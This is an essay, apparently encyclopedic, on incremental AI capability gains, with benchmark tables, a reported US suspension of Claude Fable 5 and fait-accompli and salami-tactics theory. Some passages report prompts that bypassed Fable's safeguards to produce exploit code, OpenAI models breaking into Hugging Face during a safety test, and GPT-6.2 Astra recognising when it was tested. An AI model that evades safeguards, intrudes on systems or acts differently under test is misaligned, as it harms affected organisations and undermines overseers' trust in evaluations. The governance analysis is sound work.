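# Slow collective responses to incremental capability gains in frontier AI development

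## Why progress in small steps raises a problem of response

Frontier AI development means building AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The few companies that do this, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known as frontier developers. They seldom make a large jump in capability in a single release. More often they publish an update, train an existing model further, let it compute for longer or connect it to new tools, then do the same again some weeks later. An incremental step is a capability gain small enough, compared with the previous system, that it need not trigger a new review or response. Many such steps can add up to a large change, and it is unclear who, if anyone, responds to that change as a whole.

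### Who would have to respond

Developers see a new model before anyone else does. Most large developers have committed to a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. A typical framework names capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and commits the developer to testing for them. It also sets out the security measures, limits on release or halts that follow when a model reaches one. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the twelve used capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

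Regulators have built on these documents. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

Outside evaluators test models on behalf of developers or governments, usually shortly before release. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers now get days instead of weeks, and they often share a single access point with a usage cap, so they can't complete large tests in time. Developers grant access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side", Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios.

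The last group is rival states. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Any Chinese response to a step at the frontier has therefore so far been a response to an American company.

### The forms a capability gain takes

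The most visible gains come from new base models, which developers train from scratch with large amounts of data and computation. Developers can also train an existing model further (post-training), and this has taken up a growing share of their effort since late 2024. Both change the model itself, and most safety frameworks and laws are designed to detect danger there.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe a further group, which they call non-model gains because the base model stays as it was. They distinguish three main sources:

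- Inference gain comes from more computation at the time of use. DeepSeek-V3.2 outscored Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using between 1.5 and 2.5 times as many tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes).
- Systems gain comes from what someone builds around the model: tools, elaborate instructions, teams of cooperating agents, or fine-tuning for one narrow use. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and it became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability.
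- Asset gain comes from things that the developer does not have, for instance classified data or a government's weapons expertise. Its size is hard to estimate, since the assets are secret.

These gains cost little compared with training a base model, and outsiders can produce them after release, so rules that focus on the model miss them. Goemans and colleagues argue that testing before release cannot cover everything users will later build, and that it may become less useful as such gains grow. They do not claim that the base model has stopped mattering.

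In practice, these forms of progress mix. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system. Better training, a large scaffold of agents and a great deal of computation all contributed to that result, but readers can't tell from the article how much each contributed.

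Wider internal use is a different kind of step. A developer lets a model do more of the company's own work, including research on the next model, though the model may perform no better in tests. The news site Denar.mk, in *Anthropic шокираше*, reports that METR found internal models to have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, with many uncertainties. This is a second-hand account of an uncertain estimate, but it shows why release dates alone are a poor guide to progress. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues in the Axios report that release to the public is "no longer the important barrier for harm", since a misaligned model could do damage in training or in internal tests. For example, shortly before the report, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test.

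### The size and pace of the steps

Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score for general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. A later analysis, with data from 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models had advanced by 6 points a year.

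The table lists the reasoning models that set a record, using Epoch AI's scores from that later analysis. The gains are differences between unrounded scores.

| Release | Model | Developer | ECI | 90% interval | Gain on last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 | 133–138 | – |
| Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 | 141–144 | 6.0 |
| Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 144.6 | 143–147 | 2.0 |
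| Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 145–149 | 2.4 |
| Jun 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 | 146–151 | 0.5 |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | none given | 2.5 |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 | 149–152 | 0.3 |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.1 | 151–155 | 2.8 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 | 153–157 | 2.0 |
| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 | 154–160 | 1.2 |
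| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 | 156–161 | 2.3 |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 159–165 | 3.2 |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 159–166 | 0.8 |

The typical step is about two points, which is less than the uncertainty of most of the scores. Epoch gives intervals for both scores in ten neighbouring pairs, and in nine of those pairs the intervals overlap. Yet over 21 months the steps add up to almost 26 points, and the first and last intervals in the table are more than 20 points apart. Anyone who compares only the newest release with the one before it may well doubt that much has happened.

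The steps also come quickly. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes at the top up to June 2026, and Epoch AI puts the median time at the top at about seven weeks. The count includes leads of any size, and Epoch warns that some of these differences fall within the margin of error. In the last row of the table, for example, the leader depends on which version of the data is used. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in the data behind the seven-week figure, but Claude Fable 5 led by 0.8 in the later data. Scores shift a little whenever Epoch refits the index. Epoch also acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the results they report, and it tries to offset this with its own tests and independent leaderboards.

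More recent releases fit the pattern loosely. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, and its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, promised better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which uses a separate index with its own scale, put GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol two points above its predecessor. Sol's small gain brought it level with GPT-6 Astra at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. A release can therefore advance the frontier only slightly and still make a recent frontier capability available to many more users.

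### Progress is not always smooth

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, also from November 2026, scored 174 on the ECI, up from the previous record of 169. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) call the jump notable and above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but note that it is one data point.

Jumps on single benchmarks can be far larger. RoboDojo tests whether a model can control a simulated two-armed robot. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6 per cent on it and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, according to the Hindustan Times, while the same 0.1 version update raised the score on a software engineering benchmark only from 56.3 to 69.9 per cent. A general index averages out such differences. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall in an earlier edition of the ECI, but 170 in mathematics and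 164 in software engineering, where it trailed an older competitor.

High scores also may not carry over into ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. So a small rise on the index may hide a large increase in some dangerous skill, and a large rise may change little in practice.

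### The argument

The worry about small steps comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each step is too small to trigger a response.
2. Each accepted step becomes the baseline for the next, that is, the state of affairs against which people judge the new model.
3. Steps are hard to reverse.
4. So people accept, piece by piece, a total change that they would have refused at once.

The ECI figures make the first premise plausible, but a gain that looks small on an index can still cross a threshold the developer set in advance, as GPT-6.2 Astra did. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which calls it the company's first externally released model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at that level needs safeguards against severe harm before release, and OpenAI reports that it heightened its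 monitoring. So a point release did trigger a response, at least from its developer, though Zvi doubts that the response was adequate.

The same documentation illustrates the second premise. OpenAI uses the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, as the standard and reports that the new models performed about as well on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Zvi objects that equal scores mean falling behind, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder with each generation.

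A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone may download. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test, the open-weight GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Goemans and colleagues point out that the method for building a scaffold also spreads freely once people know it. Withdrawing a closed model would therefore delay access to its capabilities by some months at most if an open model of similar ability were on its way.

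Part of the conclusion, that people would have refused the whole change had it come at once, does not follow from the premises. Regulators in 2024 never faced a single step from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, so the claim rests on a guess about what they would have done. They might have accepted the jump for its benefits. They might also have lacked the means to refuse it, in which case the size of the steps would explain little.

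### Three readings of the same conduct

Small steps may be a deliberate strategy. A developer, or a state behind it, might keep each step below the point at which others would act, counting on their reluctance to object to a small change. The release record cannot establish this intent. That would require evidence that someone chose the size or timing of a step to avoid a response.

Another explanation is that the small steps are a by-product of competition. Companies release a model as soon as it beats a rival's, and nobody plans the overall progress. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets Epoch's figures partly in this way, as a sign of much fiercer competition, with more frequent but smaller jumps. However, in seven of the twelve changes of leader in the table above, OpenAI overtook one of its own models. Pressure from rivals may still have set the pace, but a company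 that keeps replacing its own leading product may also have other reasons, such as lower costs or a training process that continually yields usable improvements.

The remaining reading is that small steps are the cautious way to proceed. Developers call this iterative deployment. They release a series of slightly more capable systems so that they and society can learn from each before the next arrives. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 offers some support for this reading, since the company found that the new models' safeguards were easier to bypass than before and adjusted the models' refusals in response. But this kind of learning takes time and trustworthy tests. Evaluators who get days instead of weeks have little time, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, which could make its test results less trustworthy.

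A company may take small steps as a strategy, because it is caught in a race, or out of caution. More than one of these explanations may be true of the same company, and they call for different remedies. If the steps are a strategy, others would have to attach consequences to small moves. If the company is caught in a race, it would need some assurance that its rivals will slow down too. If the steps are a form of caution, large jumps would be the greater danger, and it would be sensible to keep the steps small and leave more time between them.

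## Fait accompli: changing the facts first and leaving the response to others

A fait accompli is a change to the status quo that one side makes without the other's consent, leaving the other to accept it or take on the burden of reversing it. Security scholars have studied it mainly in disputes over land, where a state occupies an island or a border district and waits to see whether the owner will fight. If AI developers use small steps as a strategy, each release would have to work somewhat like this. Whether it can depends on how easily others can undo a release and how much they would lose by doing so.

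### Taking, threatening and conquering

Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University (not the Google DeepMind author of that name), explains the idea with a robbery in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018). A gunman meets a wealthy man holding his wallet. He can shoot the man and take the wallet (brute force), demand the wallet and threaten to shoot (coercion), or grab the wallet and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back (fait accompli). Altman's historical examples are Iraq's conquest of Kuwait in 1990 for brute force, Germany's acquisition of the Sudetenland in 1938 for coercion, and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 for the fait accompli.

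Coercion works only if the victim gives in, so the victim has to believe the threat. A state that simply takes what it wants doesn't need credibility to make the gain, although credibility helps it keep control afterwards. Unlike brute force, which disables the opponent, a fait accompli leaves the opponent able to fight back, so Altman considers it viable only for limited aims.

A fait accompli can be achieved without soldiers and in one step. War on the Rocks, a website on strategy, cites Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, a single decisive act carried out without threats. Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt that autumn, but American pressure made them withdraw, and Egypt kept the canal.

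### Who has to start the fight

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that when both sides in a confrontation dread a collision, the side that has already arranged matters to its liking often has the advantage, because the other side then has the last chance to avoid the collision.

Before a seizure, the defender only has to deter, which it can do by issuing a warning and acting only if the other side moves. Afterwards, it has to compel the other side to give something up. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, traces this distinction to Schelling (1960) and notes that scholars expect the two kinds of threat to work differently. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, quoted in *Salami Tactics* (2021), described the change of roles: "The former defender is now the potential challenger". If only an attack can restore the old position, the defender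 must start the war itself, knowing that war will probably leave it worse off than giving way would.

As a simplified example, suppose the land is worth *v* to the defender, and trying to retake it would succeed with probability *p* and cost *c* whether or not it succeeded. Fighting brings the defender *pv − c* on average and giving way brings nothing, so the defender will let the land go if *v* is less than *c/p*. If *p* is 0.5 and *c* is 10, the challenger can keep any land worth less than 20 to the defender.

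In practice, the challenger has to guess all three numbers. The defender may also value the land far above its material worth, for instance because it expects that giving way would invite another seizure. In the US Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, an interviewee named Colas describes the difficulty of a seizure that does not seem big enough for a war but that someone still has to stop.

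The calculation doesn't explain why the challenger takes the land instead of bargaining for it. If the defender would rather lose the land than fight, it might also agree to hand it over, and a deal would spare both sides the risk of war. The political scientist Ahmer Tarar modelled this choice formally in *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016). War on the Rocks reports that he traces the tactic to a commitment problem, in which a deal could benefit both sides but one of them cannot trust the other to keep it. A government might, for example, promise to give up a disputed valley next year and then use the year to fortify it. A neighbour that expects this would do better to seize the valley while it is empty. If Tarar is right, states should seize less land and bargain more where someone can enforce their promises.

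### How often states take land this way

In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), Altman examined whether states make their gains mostly by threatening or by taking. He studied territory because he considered it the best single issue for comparing the two. He counted 112 land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, but only thirteen publicly declared coercive threats that led a state to cede territory.

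The ratio depends on how Altman sorted the cases. In his 2018 presentation, he classes attempts to conquer entire states as brute force, and attempts to conquer small parts of states, which he calls land grabs, as faits accomplis. This rule is practical because historians can establish what a state tried to seize more easily than what it hoped the victim would do. But it captures the hope of avoiding war only indirectly. Seizing a border district would count as a fait accompli even if the government was ready for a full war over it. The count of threats would miss a state that gave up land after a private warning.

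Both totals also include only successes. States gained land more often by taking it than by making threats, but without counts of the failures, the totals cannot show whether a seizure was more likely to succeed than a threat. Governments presumably also choose targets they expect to keep, so some of the 112 successes may reflect a good choice of target more than the strength of the tactic.

Using more complete data than earlier studies, Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to conquer parts of states had remained far more common than scholars thought. The earlier studies had credited a norm of territorial integrity (the rule that states must not take each other's land by force) with nearly ending conquest after 1975. Before 1945, challengers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory, whereas today they more often seize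 a small region and then try to avoid war. They increasingly pick places with few inhabitants and no garrison, and seizures of such places have not declined. Altman concludes that the constraint on states applies to aggression likely to cause war, rather than to changing borders in itself. A strong rule against a large act can thus do little to prevent smaller acts of the same kind, as the argument about AI also predicts.

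Altman's book *Taking Territory* (2026) extends the data to 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), an announcement from Dartmouth College. Dividing the earlier 112 by this 175 would not give a success rate, because the 112 were successful seizures over a shorter period. The book also covers when conquest turns violent, and it attributes many of the wars since 1945 to faits accomplis that went wrong.

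### When the defender fights back

The risk of war varies widely with the target. Altman counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918 (28 of them "unique") and finds that only one provoked a war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of them. Land borders have been more dangerous. Nuclear powers have fought each other twice: China and the Soviet Union over Zhenbao Island in 1969, and India and Pakistan at Kargil in Kashmir in 1999. Altman presents both clashes as reasons to study the tactic.

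The one island seizure that led to war was Argentina's invasion of the Falklands, a British territory in the South Atlantic that Argentina also claims. In early 1982 about 1,800 people lived there, defended by fewer than a hundred Royal Marines. Argentina's military government, under General Leopoldo Galtieri, faced a recession and street protests. Britain had announced it would withdraw its naval patrol ship from the area, which suggested to the junta that Britain was losing interest in the islands. Argentine forces landed on 2 April and took the capital within hours, under orders to avoid killing British troops. The junta expected Britain to protest and then negotiate while Argentina held the islands.

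Instead Britain sent a naval task force within three days. Its troops landed on 21 May, and the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June. The war killed 649 Argentines, 255 British servicemen and three islanders. Galtieri lost power within days, and military rule in Argentina ended the following year.

The junta misjudged the islands' value to the British government, though it may have judged their material worth correctly. The National Interest's *South China Sea* argues that whether a state strikes back at once or waits depends on how visible the seizure was and on the value of the territory, which may be purely symbolic. The Falklands had great symbolic value once Argentina invaded them, and the whole world could see the invasion.

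Galtieri's position at home probably made the mistake more likely. *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, a thesis that includes the Falklands among its cases, finds that badly informed leaders at high risk of overthrow make seizures that are more likely to escalate. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argue that the material or ethnic value of the land largely fails to explain these disputes, and that officers often seize small areas to seek promotion or political office. A seizure that looks like a careful test of the defender's resolve may therefore be driven mainly by politics or careers within the attacking state.

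### Tripwires and declarations

A defender can try to prevent this by announcing in advance what it will not tolerate, but Altman says that a clear declaratory policy is "no panacea". His 2015 thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, identifies four kinds of grey area in red lines that leave room for a fait accompli. Even if the declaration is perfectly clear, the defender must still decide after the seizure whether to act on it, and by then acting means starting a fight.

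Altman thinks tripwires are often the better tool. A tripwire is a small force that could not stop an attack, but an attacker would have to overrun it, and the government that sent it would then find it hard to do nothing. His precedent is West Berlin, where the Western garrisons could not have held the city against the Soviet army. He also calls the lack of Japanese troops on the Senkaku Islands, which China claims, a serious vulnerability. But he warns that sending the troops may itself provoke the other side, and may even amount to a fait accompli. He adds that an ally's soldiers may not deter enough, while American soldiers may not be worth the risk and expense.

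The Falklands are a further reason for doubt, because Argentina attacked even though the marines there were in effect a tripwire. It spared their lives, trying to take the islands without giving Britain a reason to fight.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

How hard it is to reverse the release of an AI model depends largely on who holds a copy. A developer can withdraw a model hosted on servers it controls, and a government with authority over the developer can force it to. The US government did roughly this in June 2026.

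Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got round Fable's safeguards. With these prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that, according to public reporting, a US company took the matter to senior officials.

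On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

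The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified this. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. The company had an interest in saying so, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The government did not publicly disclose a specific threat. According to the Atlantic Council, an unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

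The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after the letter, the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back only for US organisations that the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

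In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to report serious bypasses quickly.

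Reversing the launch was therefore technically easy, at least for a government with power over the company, so *p* in the earlier calculation was close to one. The reversal also did little harm to the government and mostly harmed Anthropic and the customers who lost the model overnight. The letter reversed the burden that Snyder and Diesing described, since Anthropic now had to earn permission while the government could wait. Even the launch fits the definition of a fait accompli poorly, because the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the preceding weeks and knew the launch was coming.

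But the reversal did not last. The same underlying model came back with a better filter and a set of promises. The government may have found a flaw and used its leverage to get it fixed, in which case the suspension worked. Or officials may have found that they couldn't keep a popular product offline for long on disputed evidence. The parties negotiated the terms in private, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more. A report about safeguards prompted the order three days after officials had let the launch go ahead, so the case doesn't show that governments respond to small gains in capability either.

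The procedure was improvised as well. Mondaq describes as novel the claim that giving someone access to a model counts as an export. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order had no interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). The Atlantic Council wants Congress to pass a law setting out a public process, and Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear statute. Such a law would be closer to a tripwire than a warning is, because developers would know before launch that violating it brings consequences.

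One rival, OpenAI, changed its conduct at once. On 26 June it announced that, at the administration's request, it would limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the government had approved, thus seeking approval before acting rather than presenting a fait accompli.

### Open weights and internal use

None of this would have worked on a model with public weights, because nobody can recall one. In the earlier calculation, *c/p* grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so attempting a recall would not be worthwhile even if the release were very harmful. Governments cannot undo the release, though they can still punish the developer or prepare defences.

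Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares the Fable order with the "Crypto Wars" of the 1990s, when the United States tried to restrict the export of strong encryption. US authorities investigated the creator of PGP, an encryption program, for exporting munitions. The policy failed because encryption had become freely available around the world, and the controls then mainly disadvantaged American companies. According to the article, frontier AI currently differs in two ways. Developers provide the leading closed models as a service, and frontier models usually need a data centre to run, so even someone who obtained the weights would need the resources of a large corporation or a state. The article adds that open models keep improving and often need much less hardware.

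The R Street Institute goes further and argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, as there are for goods with serial numbers. Fable 5 is a partial counterexample, because Anthropic's control over access was enough to take the model offline within hours. The objection is stronger against the order's literal demand to separate foreign users from American ones, which Anthropic could not do. The objection seems largely right for open weights, with computer hardware as the main chokepoint left.

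A fait accompli forces the other side to choose how to respond to a changed situation, so the other side has to know about the change. When a developer uses an unreleased model for its own research, outsiders may not know there is anything to respond to. By the time they find out, the developer may have used the model to write code, make discoveries or train a successor, and switching off the original would not undo any of that. Internal use may therefore be harder to reverse than a hosted release, even though the model never leaves the company's servers.

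The Fable order did apply inside the company, barring Anthropic's foreign employees from both models. For Mythos 5, that ban lasted two weeks, until Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted those employees, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* reports. But officials could name the models in an order only because Anthropic had revealed them, through joint testing and then a public launch. A developer that kept a model entirely to itself would not have to do either.

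## Salami tactics: gaining by repeated small steps, and when it fails

A limited fait accompli brings only a limited gain, so a state that wants more has to repeat it. Salami tactics are the repeated use of such faits accomplis against a rival, each too small to provoke major retaliation. If AI developers are deliberately taking small steps, they are following roughly this strategy. Whether the tactic works depends largely on what the rival expects after the first step. Two formal models differ on whether a rival that foresees the later steps will stop them.

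### From Hungarian politics to the Cold War

In the late 1940s the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted that he had beaten his domestic rivals by "cutting them off like slices of salami". His main target was the Smallholders' Party, the leading party of the centre-right. He called his opponents fascists or friends of fascists, and so got them to expel their right wing, then their centre, then the more independent part of their left, until only politicians willing to work with the Communists remained. The historian Norman Stone thinks the phrase may have come from one of Rákosi's opponents, the anti-communist Zoltán Pfeiffer.

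Rákosi's victims did much of the slicing themselves, but when Thomas Schelling took up the term in *Arms and Influence*, he used it for something a state does to a rival that is watching. He joked that a child must have invented salami tactics. A child told not to go into the water sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades deeper, and soon its parents are calling to it not to swim out of sight. The parents never see the child clearly break the rule. Schelling thought each superpower could wear away the other's sphere of influence this way. In a passage that *Salami Tactics* quotes, he added that an intruder who meets resistance can pretend the trespass was an accident, and so avoid both the other side's reaction and a visible retreat.

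The tactic also makes a defender's threats less believable. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the same book, Schelling writes that the problem with threatening war is keeping the threat from sounding like a bluff. This becomes harder as the intrusion gets smaller.

### Maass's definition

Scholars went on using the term loosely for decades. In 2021 the political scientist Richard Maass gave it a definition with four features:

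- The two sides are in an enduring rivalry, in which each treats the other's gain as its own loss.
- The moves are faits accomplis. They can be as modest as a longer patrol route or a new fortification.
- Each move is limited, so that the rival would lose more by reversing it than by living with it.
- The state may well repeat the move.

The first feature excludes isolated gains, such as China's recovery of Hong Kong. Maass treats salami tactics as a policy, not an outcome, so the last feature does not require the state to have a plan for the whole campaign, and even a single failed attempt can qualify. This makes the tactic hard to identify from outside. A government that takes one islet and stops may have wanted only that islet, or the reaction may have deterred it from taking a second.

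### When the rival gives way

Maass models the decision as a game with two moves. The state first decides whether to carry out a fait accompli. If it does, it loses *c* and gains influence *i*, and it may also hope for later gains, *y*. The rival then accepts or retaliates. If the rival accepts, it loses *i* and expects to lose a further *x* to later steps. If it retaliates, it loses *r*, inflicts a punishment *u* on the state, and has a probability *v* of reversing the step, which would save both *i* and *x*.

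Accepting therefore costs the rival *i + x*. Retaliating costs it *r* plus the losses it fails to prevent, (1 − *v*)(*i + x*). Accepting is cheaper when

*r > v(i + x)*

or in words, when retaliation costs more than the present and future influence the rival expects to save. This is the earlier rule for a single land grab in different letters, with one new element: *x*, the fear of what comes next.

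The following numbers are invented to illustrate the rule.

| Cost of retaliation (*r*) | Chance of reversal (*v*) | Loss now (*i*) | Feared later loss (*x*) | Expected saving, *v(i + x)* | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | accepts |
| 3 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | retaliates |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | retaliates |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | accepts |

The rival would resist a single loss of 10, but it accepts ten successive losses of 1 as long as it believes each will be the last. If it knew at the first step that nine more were coming, it would retaliate at once, because with a 0.5 chance of reversal it would save 5 on average and lose only 3 by retaliating. At that chance, slicing works only if the rival underestimates the later steps. If the chance were 0.1, the rival would accept the whole loss at once, so the state would have no need to slice.

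The state, for its part, gains from an uncontested step if *i + y* is greater than *c*. So the slice must be larger than *c − y* to be worth taking, and smaller than *r/v − x* for the rival to tolerate it. A slice of the right size exists only if *r > v(c + x − y)*. Maass derives five conditions from this inequality, and in each case the state can do something to bring the condition about:

1. Retaliation would cost the rival a lot. The state can fortify its position, threaten to hit back or declare the area a core interest.
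2. The rival is unlikely to reverse the step. The state tries to change the situation on the ground before the rival has decided what to do.
3. The step is cheap. Places of secondary interest to the rival are best, particularly if sympathetic locals or private adventurers will do the work.
4. The rival has little fear of further steps. The state offers a legal or moral justification, or blames someone else. Hitler defended the annexation of Austria as national self-determination.
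5. The state expects further gains. Even a failed step may show it how much the rival cares.

The last two conditions are hard to meet together, because the state has to expect to take more steps while its rival expects few. Maass notes that frequent and brazen moves make a state look as if nothing will satisfy it. Success with the first few steps can therefore make the next one more dangerous.

A state may also take the step when it is sure the rival will retaliate. It then compares what it can expect to keep, (1 − *v*)(*i + y*), with what it would lose from the step and the punishment, *c + u*. It may accept the punishment if reversal is unlikely and the prize is valuable.

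### Florida, 1810 to 1819

Maass's first case is how the United States acquired Florida from Spain. Thomas Jefferson had wanted the Gulf Coast because American exports reached the sea through it, but he failed to buy Florida. When James Madison became president in 1809, Spain was fighting a civil war, and rebellions were spreading through its American empire.

In 1810 President James Madison sent an agent to tell settlers in West Florida that the United States would welcome them if they broke with Spain. Rebels seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge that September, and Madison annexed the district a month later. In March 1812 another of his agents gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, who took the border town of Fernandina and Amelia Island. When Britain protested, Madison disavowed the agent but told the governor of Georgia not to make the men give the land back. Mobile surrendered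 without a fight in April 1813. In 1818, under President James Monroe, General Andrew Jackson marched into Florida with more than 1,000 men to fight the Seminole and captured every remaining Spanish fort except St Augustine. Monroe countermanded the order to take St Augustine.

Monroe rebuked Jackson so firmly that the Spanish negotiator, Luis de Onís, believed the general had acted on his own. But Monroe's Secretary of State, John Quincy Adams, used the captured forts as leverage. He warned Onís that if they didn't settle soon, Spain would have no Florida left to cede, and he threatened to recognise the rebel republics of Latin America. The European powers had already agreed to deny Spain military aid. In the treaty of 1819, Spain ceded Florida, and the United States took on up to $5 million of private claims against Spain and accepted a fixed border with Spanish Mexico.

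Fighting would have put Spain's whole empire at risk and could not have won Florida back, while the United States had relied mainly on a few agents and one short campaign. Spanish leaders' chief demand was the treaty's border clause, which was meant to calm Spain's fear of further losses. Six years later, Adams told his envoy in Mexico, by then independent, to ask about moving that border. Still, Florida was finally transferred by treaty. The faits accomplis had left Spain with so little to hold on to that it agreed to sell the rest of its claim, so in this case salami tactics led to a bargain rather than replacing one.

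### Georgia and Crimea, 2008 and 2014

In August 2008 Russia detached Abkhazia and South Ossetia from Georgia in a five-day war. For years it had subsidised separatists in South Ossetia and handed out Russian passports there. When Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili, answered separatist attacks with an assault, he gave Vladimir Putin a pretext for war. Russian troops later moved border fences further into Georgia at night, taking small amounts of additional land. The United States flew a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and sent humanitarian aid but did little else.

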